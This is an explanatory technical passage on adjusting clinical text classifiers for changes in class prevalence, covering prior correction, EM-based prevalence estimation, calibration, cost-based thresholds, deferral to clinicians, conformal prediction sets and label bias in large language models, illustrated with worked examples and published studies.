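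Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a note a score of 0.80, and the clinic's prevalence is 2%. The weight for "case" is 0.80 × 0.02/0.50, or 0.032, and the weight for "non-case" is 0.20 × 0.98/0.50, or 0.392. The corrected probability is 0.032/(0.032 + 0.392), about 0.075.

Correction turns a raw score of 0.98 into 0.5. A clinic that wants to flag only notes that are more likely than not to be cases can correct every score and keep a cut-off of 0.5, or flag the same notes by leaving the scores alone and raising the cut-off to 0.98.

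With two classes, the correction multiplies every note's odds by the same number, 1/49 in the example above. The notes stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive, applies the correction to log odds. It subtracts the log odds of the training prevalence and adds those of the local prevalence, which a hospital can take from its own resistance records. In the example, the net change is −3.89 for every note.

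With three or more classes, correcting for prevalence can change how reports rank by their probability of belonging to a class. The hypothetical incident-report classifier was trained on equal classes and is used where 60% of reports are falls, 38% are medication errors and 2% are patient mix-ups. If it gives one report a probability of 0.60 for a mix-up and 0.40 for a fall, and another 0.58 for a mix-up and 0.42 for a medication error, the corrected probability of a mix-up is 4.8% for the first report and 6.8% for the second. The second report now ranks higher because falls are more common than medication errors.

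The old prevalence in the formula has to be the prior reflected in the classifier's scores. That prior depends on the training method as well as the share of cases in the training data. Large language models that work from instructions have no known training prior, and a later section covers them.

### Estimating the new prevalence from the share flagged

Many clinics don't know their prevalence, but they can count how many notes the classifier flags. Some of the flags are true cases and some are false alarms:

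share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it flags 8% of the clinic's notes, the confusion-matrix method gives a prevalence of (8% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or about 3.5%. With several classes, there is one equation for each label, and a computer solves them together. The incident-report classifier labels 55.6% of the hospital's reports as falls, 36.5% as medication errors and 8.0% as mix-ups. Solving its three equations recovers the true shares of 60%, 38% and 2%.

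The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately the false-positive rate was measured. If the 5% comes from a benchmark with 100 non-cases, its confidence interval is about 2% to 11%, so the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. When the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the share flagged, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Lipton and colleagues set such estimates to zero.

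### Estimating it from the scores themselves

Counting flags treats a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses every score. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique that alternates between filling in missing information, here the true labels, and re-estimating a quantity from it. It works as follows:

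1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every raw score to the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence scores five notes. Round 1 uses the training prevalence as its estimate, so the scores don't change, and their average, 42%, becomes the next estimate. Round 2 corrects the raw scores for a prevalence of 42% instead of 50%, which lowers them all, and their average is 37%. A third round gives 34%, and the estimate eventually settles at 29%.

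| Note | Raw score (round 1) | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **42%** | **37%** | **29%** |

Each round has to start from the raw scores, because correcting the previous round's output would count the change in prevalence more than once. Five notes are far too few for a real estimate, but the steps are the same for 50,000.

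The final estimate is the prevalence that makes the observed set of notes most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby values but not necessarily the highest overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved, in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, that the likelihood function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

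Saerens and colleagues tested EM on three small datasets of medical measurements, training neural networks on 50 patients from each class and testing them at 20% prevalence. EM estimated the prevalence at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, compared with 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5% for the confusion-matrix method. After EM correction, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. The paper presents these as clear gains, but always choosing the larger class would have given 80% accuracy. Accuracy for diabetes and liver disorders stayed below that even after correction with the true prevalence.

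### Why the scores need calibrating first

EM treats the classifier's scores as correct probabilities, so if a network systematically gives too much probability to one class, EM overestimates that class's prevalence. Correction can also enlarge errors in the raw scores. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a note a probability of 0.98 when the correct probability for balanced data is 0.90. At 2% prevalence, the corrected score is 50% but should be 16%.

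Alexandari and colleagues calibrate the model on held-out labelled data before running EM. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides a network's raw scores by a single number. This reduces overconfidence but can leave a class's average probability too high or too low. Their bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's score.

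They also set EM's old prevalence to the average calibrated score on the held-out data instead of the share of cases. Suppose half the held-out notes are cases but the average score is 0.56. If the old prevalence were set to 50%, EM would report a rise even for new notes exactly like the held-out ones. If it were set to 56%, EM would return 56% and leave the scores unchanged.

Calibration made a large difference in their tests, which used images. In one of the hardest, with ten classes in very uneven proportions, the typical squared error in the estimated prevalence ratios was 0.0080 for EM without calibration, 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected scaling. A confusion-matrix method that needs no calibration had an error of 0.0009, so it was much more accurate than EM unless EM used bias-corrected scaling. On retinal photographs, the researchers raised the share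 of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. EM correction then improved accuracy by 1.6 points without calibration and by 3.7 points with bias-corrected scaling.

### Intervals, error bounds and incremental updating

A single estimated prevalence does not show how uncertain it is, and several recent papers try to measure that uncertainty. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) starts from the confusion-matrix method. It puts a confidence interval around every cell of the matrix and around the share of new texts that receives each label, then uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest prevalence ratio for each class that fits all the intervals at once. The result is valid for small samples if label shift holds. On news articles, images and mixed data, it gave shorter intervals than an earlier method that solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers. However,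 six classes require 42 intervals, and each needs a confidence level well above 95% for the whole set to be valid at 95%.

Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, sort the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled texts. Their Bayesian model estimates how cases and non-cases are distributed across the bins, and finds the range of prevalences that could have produced the bin counts in the new data. Moving every score towards the positive class barely affected the model, because the bin boundaries moved with the scores. When the classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.86 and the labelled set was more than half the size of the new one, the model's intervals were narrower than those from rerunning EM on repeated resamples of the data. EM had the second-narrowest intervals and often a smaller average error than the Bayesian model. The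 tests included online reviews, but most averaged results over prevalences spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only a few of those prevalences were typical of a rare condition.

Some notes in a real collection belong to no known class, such as a referral letter filed among radiology reports. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves an upper limit on the error these notes can cause in the maximum-likelihood estimate of prevalence, which EM computes. The limit depends on the share of such notes, not on their content. The errors can be larger when the classes are hard to tell apart. The limit is reassuring for common classes, but where only 2% of notes are cases, another 2% that belong to no known class could distort the estimate badly.

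A third approach replaces averaging with incremental updating. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the labels of the most confident predictions, then add the remaining texts one at a time, from most to least confident, correcting each with the class shares counted so far. In a ten-class image test with very uneven classes, the method's error was about a third lower than EM's after bias-corrected calibration. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method beat both. Because the new method counts labels instead of adding up probabilities, it could miss a rare condition that seldom gets the highest score.

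### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the scores are right for the clinic, the threshold depends on what errors cost. If a note has probability *p* of being a case, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed case. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

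Flores and colleagues give a slightly more general formula that clarifies what the costs mean. The cost of a missed case is how much worse it is to miss the case than to catch it, so if catching a condition early does little for the patient, the cost is low even when the condition is serious.

A clinic that counts a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag notes above 1/20, or 5%. This threshold applies to corrected scores and doesn't depend on prevalence. The matching cut-off on the raw scores does. For a model trained on equal classes:

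| Missed case ÷ false alarm | Corrected cut-off | Raw cut-off at 10% prevalence | At 2% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The default raw cut-off of 0.5 is right only when the cost ratio equals the number of non-cases per case, which is 49 at 2% prevalence. A clinic that uses this cut-off at 2% prevalence without considering that ratio accepts up to 49 false alarms to find one more case.

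Flores and colleagues point out that for a single fixed decision, the scores need to be right only around the threshold. Mistaking a 60% risk for 90% does no harm if the clinic acts at 5%. If the prevalence is uncertain, the raw scores have to be well calibrated across the whole range of possible cut-offs. At a cost ratio of 19, the raw cut-off is 0.72 at 2% prevalence and 0.84 at 1%.

Corrected scores can appear to harm rare classes. In Zhang and colleagues' most extreme tests, correction slightly raised accuracy but significantly lowered recall averaged over the classes. This can happen because choosing the most probable label treats all errors as equally bad, which favours common classes once the scores reflect how common they are. For the incident report with a 6.8% chance of being a mix-up and a 93.2% chance of being a medication error, suppose that mislabelling a mix-up is 20 times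 as bad as any other error. The expected loss is then 0.068 × 20 = 1.36 for the label "medication error" and 0.93 for "mix-up", so the hospital should treat the report as a mix-up, even though it probably isn't one.

### When the texts or the scores break the method

If the texts within each class differ between the benchmark and the clinic, the estimated prevalence can be badly wrong. The incident reports and tweets described earlier come with enough counts to try the confusion-matrix method on real classifiers, using the error rates from their balanced tests:

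| Task | Share flagged | Estimated prevalence | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risk reports, state system | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Extreme-risk reports, teaching hospital | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Tweets mentioning medicines | 2.1% | below zero | 0.26% |

The estimates for incident reports are about four and eight times too high, because the classifier raised somewhat more false alarms than in its balanced test. The estimate for tweets is too low, because the false-positive rate on the balanced set was higher than the total share of natural tweets that the networks flagged. In all three cases, a rough figure from past records would have been a better basis for correction.

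A wrong prevalence estimate can make the scores worse than leaving them uncorrected. In the earlier monitoring example, where extra false alarms pushed up the share of flagged notes, the confusion-matrix method would show a rise in prevalence that hadn't happened. The clinic would then raise every score even though its flags had become less reliable.

The method fails for very rare classes even when label shift holds and the error rates are known exactly. At 0.2% prevalence, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags about 5.2% of notes. In a sample of 10,000 notes, chance alone can move that share by up to about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.7%.

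Rescaling also has no effect on a probability of exactly zero or one. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that EM therefore cannot recover a true label that the model gave zero probability. The paper adds that if the model is miscalibrated, EM may not approach the true prevalence, however much data it receives.

### A class that the new site does not use

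Both ways of estimating prevalence assume that the two sites use the same classes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, tested what happens when they don't. Their classifier reads gene activity instead of text, but the problem is the same for any labels. They trained it on tumours sorted into six subtypes and applied it to two other patient groups whose labelling standard has only five. The missing subtype, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training data.

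In the larger group, the classifier labelled 75 of 987 tumours claudin-low, and the scoring counted all of them as errors. EM should have reduced the prevalence of claudin-low to zero, but it settled at 7.5%. The method can't tell a class that is absent from one that is merely rare, because other tumours still receive some probability of belonging to it. Telling the software that the class doesn't exist, by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest, worked much better:

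| Correction | Accuracy, 987 patients | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, 266 patients | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.59 | 63.2% | 0.50 |
| EM with six classes | 76.0% | 0.59 | 68.4% | 0.54 |
| Missing class removed | 79.7% | 0.76 | 68.4% | 0.63 |
| Missing class removed, then EM | 80.7% | 0.74 | 74.1% | 0.68 |

Much of the rise in macro-F1 in the larger group comes from removing claudin-low from the average. The six-class average includes a zero for that class, and averaging the same uncorrected predictions over the other five gives 0.70. Liu and colleagues accept that removing the class changes the evaluation rule and doesn't make the classifier better at telling tumours apart. They also say that EM raises accuracy but lowers macro-F1, though in their smaller group it improved both.

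Researchers tried several ways to detect a missing class from unlabelled predictions. One method wrongly reported a missing class in 27 of 30 simulated groups that contained all six classes, and no method was reliable when both the class mix and the inputs had changed. They recommend reading the new site's labelling rules instead.

Sites may also merge classes, which is harder to notice. In the simulations, recording one common subtype under the name of a similar one left accuracy at a respectable 79.4%, but that was 12 points lower than with the correct label list. A hospital whose incident form has no "patient identification" category probably has the same problem, because staff will file mix-ups under documentation or medication. Setting the category's probability to zero would make the classifier agree with the form, but the mix-ups would still be happening. To find them, the hospital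 would need to relabel some reports.

The reverse problem occurs when the new site has a class that the classifier was not trained on. Prior correction can't help, because it only rescales the probabilities of classes the model already has. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the share of such a class, with a confidence interval, but requires the original labelled data as well as the new texts.

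### Recalibrating on local labels

A clinic that can label some of its own notes doesn't need to assume that the texts within each class are unchanged. The simplest approach adds one constant to every note's log odds, as prior correction does, but fits the constant to local data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the share of cases in a labelled pilot sample. If a new template has raised all the scores, the fitted constant lowers them again, which a correction based on prevalence alone would not do. The audit fits the constant, sets the thresholds and measures the results on separate groups of patients.

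The most direct comparison on text is *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which moved classifiers of five emotions between text collections. It measured the excess Brier score, which is the extra squared error of a transferred classifier compared with one trained on the new collection.

| Correction | Labels needed from the new collection | Average excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.112 |
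| EM | None | 0.122 to 0.125 |
| Prior correction with known prevalences | Only the share of each class | 0.055 |
| Fitted constant | Yes | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling (constant and slope) | Yes | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression (any rising curve) | Yes | 0.023 |

Correcting for the known prevalence halved the excess error, and fitting a single constant to local labels removed nearly three quarters of it. EM increased the error slightly, even when the researchers first calibrated the scores on the original collection. Annotators of different collections probably use "fear" slightly differently, which would break the assumption EM depends on. Clinical labels such as "stigmatising" or "extreme risk" may vary between hospitals in the same way.

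In one collection, about 50 randomly chosen labels were nearly as good as the full set. Another collection needed more because its emotions were rare, so small samples often contained no examples of them. At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 50 notes contains no cases about 36% of the time.

A few hundred labels give only a rough estimate of a rare condition's prevalence. Among 300 random notes at 2% prevalence, a clinic would expect six cases, giving a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3% for the prevalence. A note that a balanced model scores at 0.80 could then have a corrected probability of anything from 3% to 15%, so with a cut-off of 5%, the clinic wouldn't know whether to flag it. If past records give a more precise estimate, the clinic can correct with that figure and keep the 300 labelled notes as a check. If the classifier flags far more or fewer of them than forecast, the texts have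 probably changed, and it is worth labelling more notes to fit the constant locally. Fitting a slope or a curve as well makes sense only with several dozen cases.

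## Passing uncertain notes to a clinician

Even with corrected probabilities and a sensible threshold, some notes remain hard to classify. A clinic can pass these to a clinician and accept the model's label for the rest. The usual measures of such a rule are coverage, the share of notes whose labels the clinic accepts automatically, and selective accuracy, the share of those labels that are right. The simplest rule accepts a label when the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, exceeds a cut-off.

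Both numbers depend on the class mix. Suppose a rule accepts 90% of non-cases and 50% of cases. It covers 70% of a balanced set but 89% of notes at 2% prevalence, because nearly all of those notes are non-cases. Suppose also that 1% of the accepted non-cases and 40% of the accepted cases have the wrong label. In 10,000 notes at 2% prevalence, the rule would produce these counts:

| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Deferred | Total |
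|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Non-cases | 8,732 | 88 | 980 | 9,800 |

Selective accuracy is 98.6%, compared with 85% on a balanced set. But the classifier labels a fifth of all the cases "non-case", and no clinician will look at them. Even if it mislabelled all 100 accepted cases, selective accuracy would still be 97.9%. Developers should therefore report coverage and errors for each class, as in this table. A clinic can then reweight the rows for its own prevalence.

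The proportion of cases among the notes passed to the clinician also falls, from 83% on the balanced set to 9% at 2% prevalence. Readers who seldom see a case may miss a larger share of them, as in some of the image-reading experiments described earlier.

### Moving a confidence cut-off

Suppose a clinic copies its cut-offs from a balanced benchmark. It automatically labels notes with raw scores above 0.90 as cases and those below 0.10 as non-cases, and defers the rest to clinicians. At 2% prevalence, a note with a raw score of 0.90 has only a 16% chance of being a case, so many of the automatic "case" labels will be wrong. A note with a raw score of 0.50 has a 2% chance, so clinicians will spend time on notes that are almost certainly non-cases. If the clinic first corrects the scores for prevalence and keeps the same cut-offs, it will instead defer notes with raw scores between about 0.84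 and 0.998.

An accuracy target doesn't ensure that a classifier finds the rare cases either. At 2% prevalence, a model that labels every note a non-case is 98% accurate, so it meets a 97% target without passing any notes to a clinician.

Several American cancer registries require 97% accuracy before they deploy a model. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, trained a neural network on pathology reports from five registries. For each task, they chose the lowest cut-off that gave 97% accuracy on validation data. They then tested the network on 441,732 reports from a sixth registry, where an earlier study had found the largest drop in performance.

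| Task | Classes | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour behaviour | 4 | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Site in the body | 70 | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 87.8% | 96.1% |
| Detailed site | 326 | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Tumour cell type | 639 | 23.9% | 95.1% |

Accuracy fell short of the target in four of the five tasks, although the researchers had not balanced the data. For cell type, about 5,100 accepted labels were wrong, compared with the 3,200 that a 97% target allows. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels. The researchers trained 1,000 versions of the network and read reports on which every version contradicted the reference label. The reference label was wrong in all the reports they inspected.

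De Angeli and colleagues estimate that a report takes about two minutes to read, so reading the 336,000 reports deferred for cell type would take about 11,200 hours. They don't report coverage by class. Two of the 639 cell types make up 41% of their data, so the accepted reports could consist largely of those two.

Setting aside uncertain cases can raise overall accuracy while the model still misses many abnormal ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), a study of digestive tract images, accuracy rose from 68% when the model accepted every image to 85% when it accepted only the quarter it was most confident about. Among those accepted images, it correctly identified 98.5% of the normal ones (specificity) but only 61% of the abnormal ones (sensitivity).

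*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that as a model defers more cases, its average accuracy on the rest can rise while its accuracy in the worst-served group declines. For models trained to be about equally accurate for every group when no cases are deferred, deferral improved accuracy in all groups.

### A deferral layer for orthopaedic notes

Ali and colleagues added a deferral layer to IndicBERT-HPA, their best classifier of English, Hindi and Punjabi orthopaedic notes. The layer never changes a label. It accepts one only if the note passes three checks:

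1. The model's confidence is at least 0.60. The researchers chose this value from six candidates between 0.50 and 0.75, using validation data, to balance accuracy against the number of deferrals.
2. The symptoms in the note support the predicted category, according to a list that physicians reviewed. The layer defers the note if the evidence is insufficient or contradicts the label.
3. The note is in the expected script for its language, without unusual mixing of scripts or too much transliteration, and contains enough clinical wording in that language.

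They tested the layer on 5,000 notes from the natural-prevalence test set and compared it with several alternatives. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 71.5% | 1,425 |
| Confidence check alone | 75.0% | 80.2% | about 743 |
| Symptom check alone | 72.0% | 82.0% | 648 |
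| Language check alone | 70.0% | 83.6% | 574 |
| All three checks | 72.3% | 84.4% | 564 |

The full layer deferred 1,385 notes, and the model had mislabeled 861 of them (62%). With the confidence check alone, about 55% of the deferred notes were mislabeled. The extra checks therefore seem to improve the selection of notes for review somewhat, though the confidence check alone achieves most of the reduction in errors.

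Readers can't tell from the table how much each check contributes. The full layer requires all three checks, so it should accept no more notes than the language check alone, but it accepts more. It also makes about 179 fewer errors than the confidence check while deferring only 135 more notes, which is impossible if the notes it accepts are a subset of those the confidence check accepts. Ali and colleagues explain that they configured each rule independently, but they don't give the separate settings.

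They also don't report coverage or errors by category. Hip complaints make up over half of the English and Hindi notes and spinal complaints under 3%, so a layer could defer nearly every spinal note in those languages with little effect on its overall coverage. A check that requires supporting evidence might also defer most of the "unknown" notes, since they contain too little of it.

### The baseline that does not match

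The larger problem is that the model scored 71.5% on the 5,000 notes but 87.9% on the full test set, from which Ali and colleagues say they drew those notes at random. The gap is more than 30 standard errors.

The mix of languages can't explain it, because accuracy is lower in all three:

| Language | Full test set | 5,000-note subset |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.3% | 73.2% |
| Hindi | 88.5% | 71.8% |
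| Punjabi | 88.0% | 69.5% |

The full test set should contain about 20,250 notes, or 15% of the collection. For both figures to be right, the model would have to be about 93% accurate on the notes outside the subset. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call the subset a "stress test", which would make sense if they had picked difficult notes, but not if they drew the notes at random. They may also have used a different version of the model or processed the notes differently.

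The discrepancy matters because the layer's benefit depends on the baseline. At 87.9% accuracy, accepting all 5,000 notes would produce about 605 errors, only slightly more than the 564 that remained after the layer deferred 1,385 notes. The layer's selective accuracy of 84.4% is also lower than the model's accuracy on the full test set.

Ali and colleagues also consider a hypothetical clinician who corrects 70% of the wrong labels among the deferred notes. Even if the clinician introduced no new errors, this would fix about 603 errors and leave 822 in the 5,000 notes, for a final accuracy of 83.6%. The study shows that the layer can pick out notes the model is likely to get wrong. To measure its practical benefit, the researchers would need to run it on the whole test set and report counts for each category.

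### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives each note a set of possible labels instead of a single label, and it offers a guarantee about errors that a confidence cut-off does not. To build 90% sets, a developer takes labelled notes not used in training, say 99 of them, and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit. If the limit is 0.80, the set for a new note contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

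A clinic can accept the model's label when the prediction set contains exactly one, and send all other reports to a clinician, including those with empty sets. For example, if the model gives an incident report a probability of 0.62 for a medication error, 0.35 for a patient mix-up and 0.03 for a fall, and the set contains the first two labels, the report goes to a clinician.

If the new notes come from the same population as the 99, on average at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label. This share is also called "coverage" in papers on prediction sets, so "capture rate" is clearer when discussing it alongside the coverage of a deferral rule.

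A change in prevalence breaks the guarantee. Sets that capture 95% of cases and 85% of non-cases have a capture rate of 90% on a balanced set but about 85% at 2% prevalence. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the labelled notes. The weight w(y) of a class is its new share divided by its old one. Moving from a balanced set to 2% prevalence gives each case a weight of 0.04 and each non-case a weight of 1.96. To decide whether a label y belongs in a new note's set, the method gives labelled note *i* the share

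w(yᵢ) ÷ [sum of w over all the labelled notes + w(y)]

and assigns the remaining share to the worst possible score. The limit is then the score that 90% of the total weight falls at or below.

With the true class proportions, this guarantee holds for samples of any size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result, provided that every class at the new site also occurs in the labelled data. If the clinic has to estimate the proportions, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the guarantee only as the sample size tends to infinity. Li and colleagues found that prediction sets fell clearly short of 90% coverage when the proportions were estimated from only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples. They therefore compute the limit for every combination of proportions consistent with the data and use the loosest one. This makes the prediction sets larger, and the guarantee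 still requires the distribution of texts within each class to stay the same.

When a test moved a street-image classifier from Singapore to Boston, the capture rate was below 90% even with the true class proportions, probably because the images within classes had changed. The larger sets stayed above 90%, but Li and colleagues warn that the margin above 90% shrinks as the samples grow.

Reweighting restores only the average capture rate, and it can lower the rate for the rare class. If the sets captured 95% of non-cases and 85% of cases on the balanced set, their overall capture rate at 2% prevalence would be 94.8%. Reweighting would then tighten the limit to bring the average down towards 90%, and the sets would capture even fewer cases.

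### What a guarantee for the rare class costs

The alternative is to set a separate limit for each class, using only labelled notes of that class. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this guarantees the capture rate within every class at any prevalence, without weights. However, it produces larger prediction sets, as *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) also notes, and so defers more notes to clinicians.

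At 2% prevalence, the classifier from earlier sections, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, flags 670 of 10,000 notes at its usual threshold and finds 180 of the 200 cases. Prediction sets that include the correct label for 99% of each class would miss only two cases. But if the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, these sets would defer about 2,640 notes to a clinician. At two minutes a note, reading the deferred notes would take 88 hours, compared with 22 hours for the 670 flagged notes, and would find 18 more cases.

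Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured this trade-off on 15 imbalanced datasets, all tabular rather than text. Ordinary prediction sets with a 90% coverage target included the correct label for only 30.5% of rare-class records on average. Setting a separate limit for each class raised this to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of records sent for review from 12.5% to 38.3%.

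Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how much a review counts relative to a false alarm. Singh and colleagues counted a missed case as equal to ten false alarms. With a threshold based on that weighting and no deferral, the average loss was equivalent to 0.340 false alarms per record, compared with 0.143 for separate limits with deferral. The second figure apparently leaves out the reviewers' time, because a stricter rule that deferred 72% of records had a loss of only 0.021. With reviews included, the separate limits are better only if a review counts for less than about half a false alarm. The researchers' break-even points start at 0.82, but their averages don't support that. If a false alarm takes only the time to read a note, a review takes just as much, and the threshold without deferral would be the better choice.

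Setting a separate limit for each class also requires enough labelled examples of every class. A 90% set needs at least nine per class, because with fewer the method must include that label in every set. In the pathology data of De Angeli and colleagues, 127 of the 639 cell types had fewer than ten reports in total, so almost every set would contain more than a hundred labels and the registry would have to read every report. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful when there are only two classes, since a set with both labels gives the reader little information.

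If the texts within a class change, even separate limits for each class lose their guarantee. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that when the change is unrestricted, no method can reliably recover the right limits without labels from the new site. Clinicians produce some of these labels when they read deferred notes, but those notes are the hardest for the model to classify, and limits based on them alone would make the prediction sets too large. The clinic also has to label a random sample of the automatically accepted notes, because that is the only way to find cases the rule wrongly let through.

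## Using a large language model without task-specific training

The corrections in the previous sections start from the proportions of each class in the training data. A large language model that works from written instructions has no such proportions to start from, but it still favours some labels, often strongly.

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes recorded each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or depression. They chose patients at random from admissions at two American hospitals, and the correct answer was "yes" 15.1% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from that percentage and each model's recall and precision.

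| Model | Recall | Precision | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 84% | 35% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 76% | 70% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 61% | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen 2, 0.5 billion | 1% | 18% | 0.7% |

Two tiny models from the same family gave opposite answers to almost every question. The large models answered "yes" about as often as the annotators did, and newer, larger releases improved mainly in precision. One weakness of the reference labels is that a medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a radiology resident the other's. The recorded prevalence of blood loss anaemia was 0.6% at one hospital and 26.5% at the other, which may reflect a real difference between the patients or different standards between the annotators.

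### The implicit prior

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* uses a model's average prediction on unlabelled texts as the model's implicit prior. A developer calculates this by running the model on several hundred notes and averaging the probability it gives to each class. If the probabilities were calibrated, the average would equal the true class shares. Otherwise, the average reflects both the true shares and the model's bias toward some classes, and the developer cannot separate the two without labels.

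The implicit prior can replace the training prevalence as the starting point for the EM method. Suppose a model gives a clinic's June notes an average probability of 30%, although only 2% are cases, and the average rises to 36% in July. If EM starts from 30%, it leaves the June scores unchanged and estimates a higher prevalence for July, whereas starting from the true 2% would make it wrongly estimate a surge in cases in June. The implicit prior therefore helps a clinic follow changes in prevalence, but it doesn't give the prevalence itself.

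### An emergency department in 2024

In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on notes from the University of California, San Francisco. The models had to decide whether each emergency patient needed admission, imaging or antibiotics, using only the history and physical examination from the first doctor's note. The researchers compared the models' answers with what actually happened.

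For each decision, the researchers first drew a balanced sample of 10,000 visits. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 recommended admission for 88% of patients, imaging for 72% and antibiotics for 38%, when the correct rate for each was 50%. The size and direction of the error therefore varied by decision, even with the same model and style of prompt. Telling GPT-4 to recommend admission only "if absolutely required" lowered its admission rate from 88% to 79%. Reversing the order of the labels in the prompt made little difference.

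The researchers then tested both models and a resident doctor on 1,000 visits sampled in real-world proportions. The ranges below cover four versions of the prompt.

| | Admission | Imaging | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 sensitivity, balanced | 92–100% | 96–98% | 91–96% |
| GPT-3.5 specificity, balanced | 7–37% | 13–23% | 21–32% |
| GPT-4 sensitivity, balanced | 98–100% | 76–90% | 50–63% |
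| GPT-4 specificity, balanced | 24–42% | 46–67% | 86–91% |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy, real proportions | 29–53% | 68–71% | 35–43% |
| GPT-4 accuracy, real proportions | 43–58% | 74% | 83% |
| Resident doctor's accuracy, real proportions | 83% | 79% | 78% |

With each model's best prompts, GPT-4 was on average eight percentage points less accurate than the doctor, and GPT-3.5 was 24 points less accurate. Most of this gap came from false positives. Even with its best admission prompt, GPT-4 recommended admitting 59% of the patients whom doctors had sent home.

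The error rates and accuracies together imply that about a quarter of the real visits ended in admission and that between 15% and 20% of patients received antibiotics. Admitting nobody would therefore have been about 75% accurate, well above GPT-4's 58%. GPT-4's 83% accuracy on antibiotics was higher than the doctor's, but never recommending them would have scored about the same.

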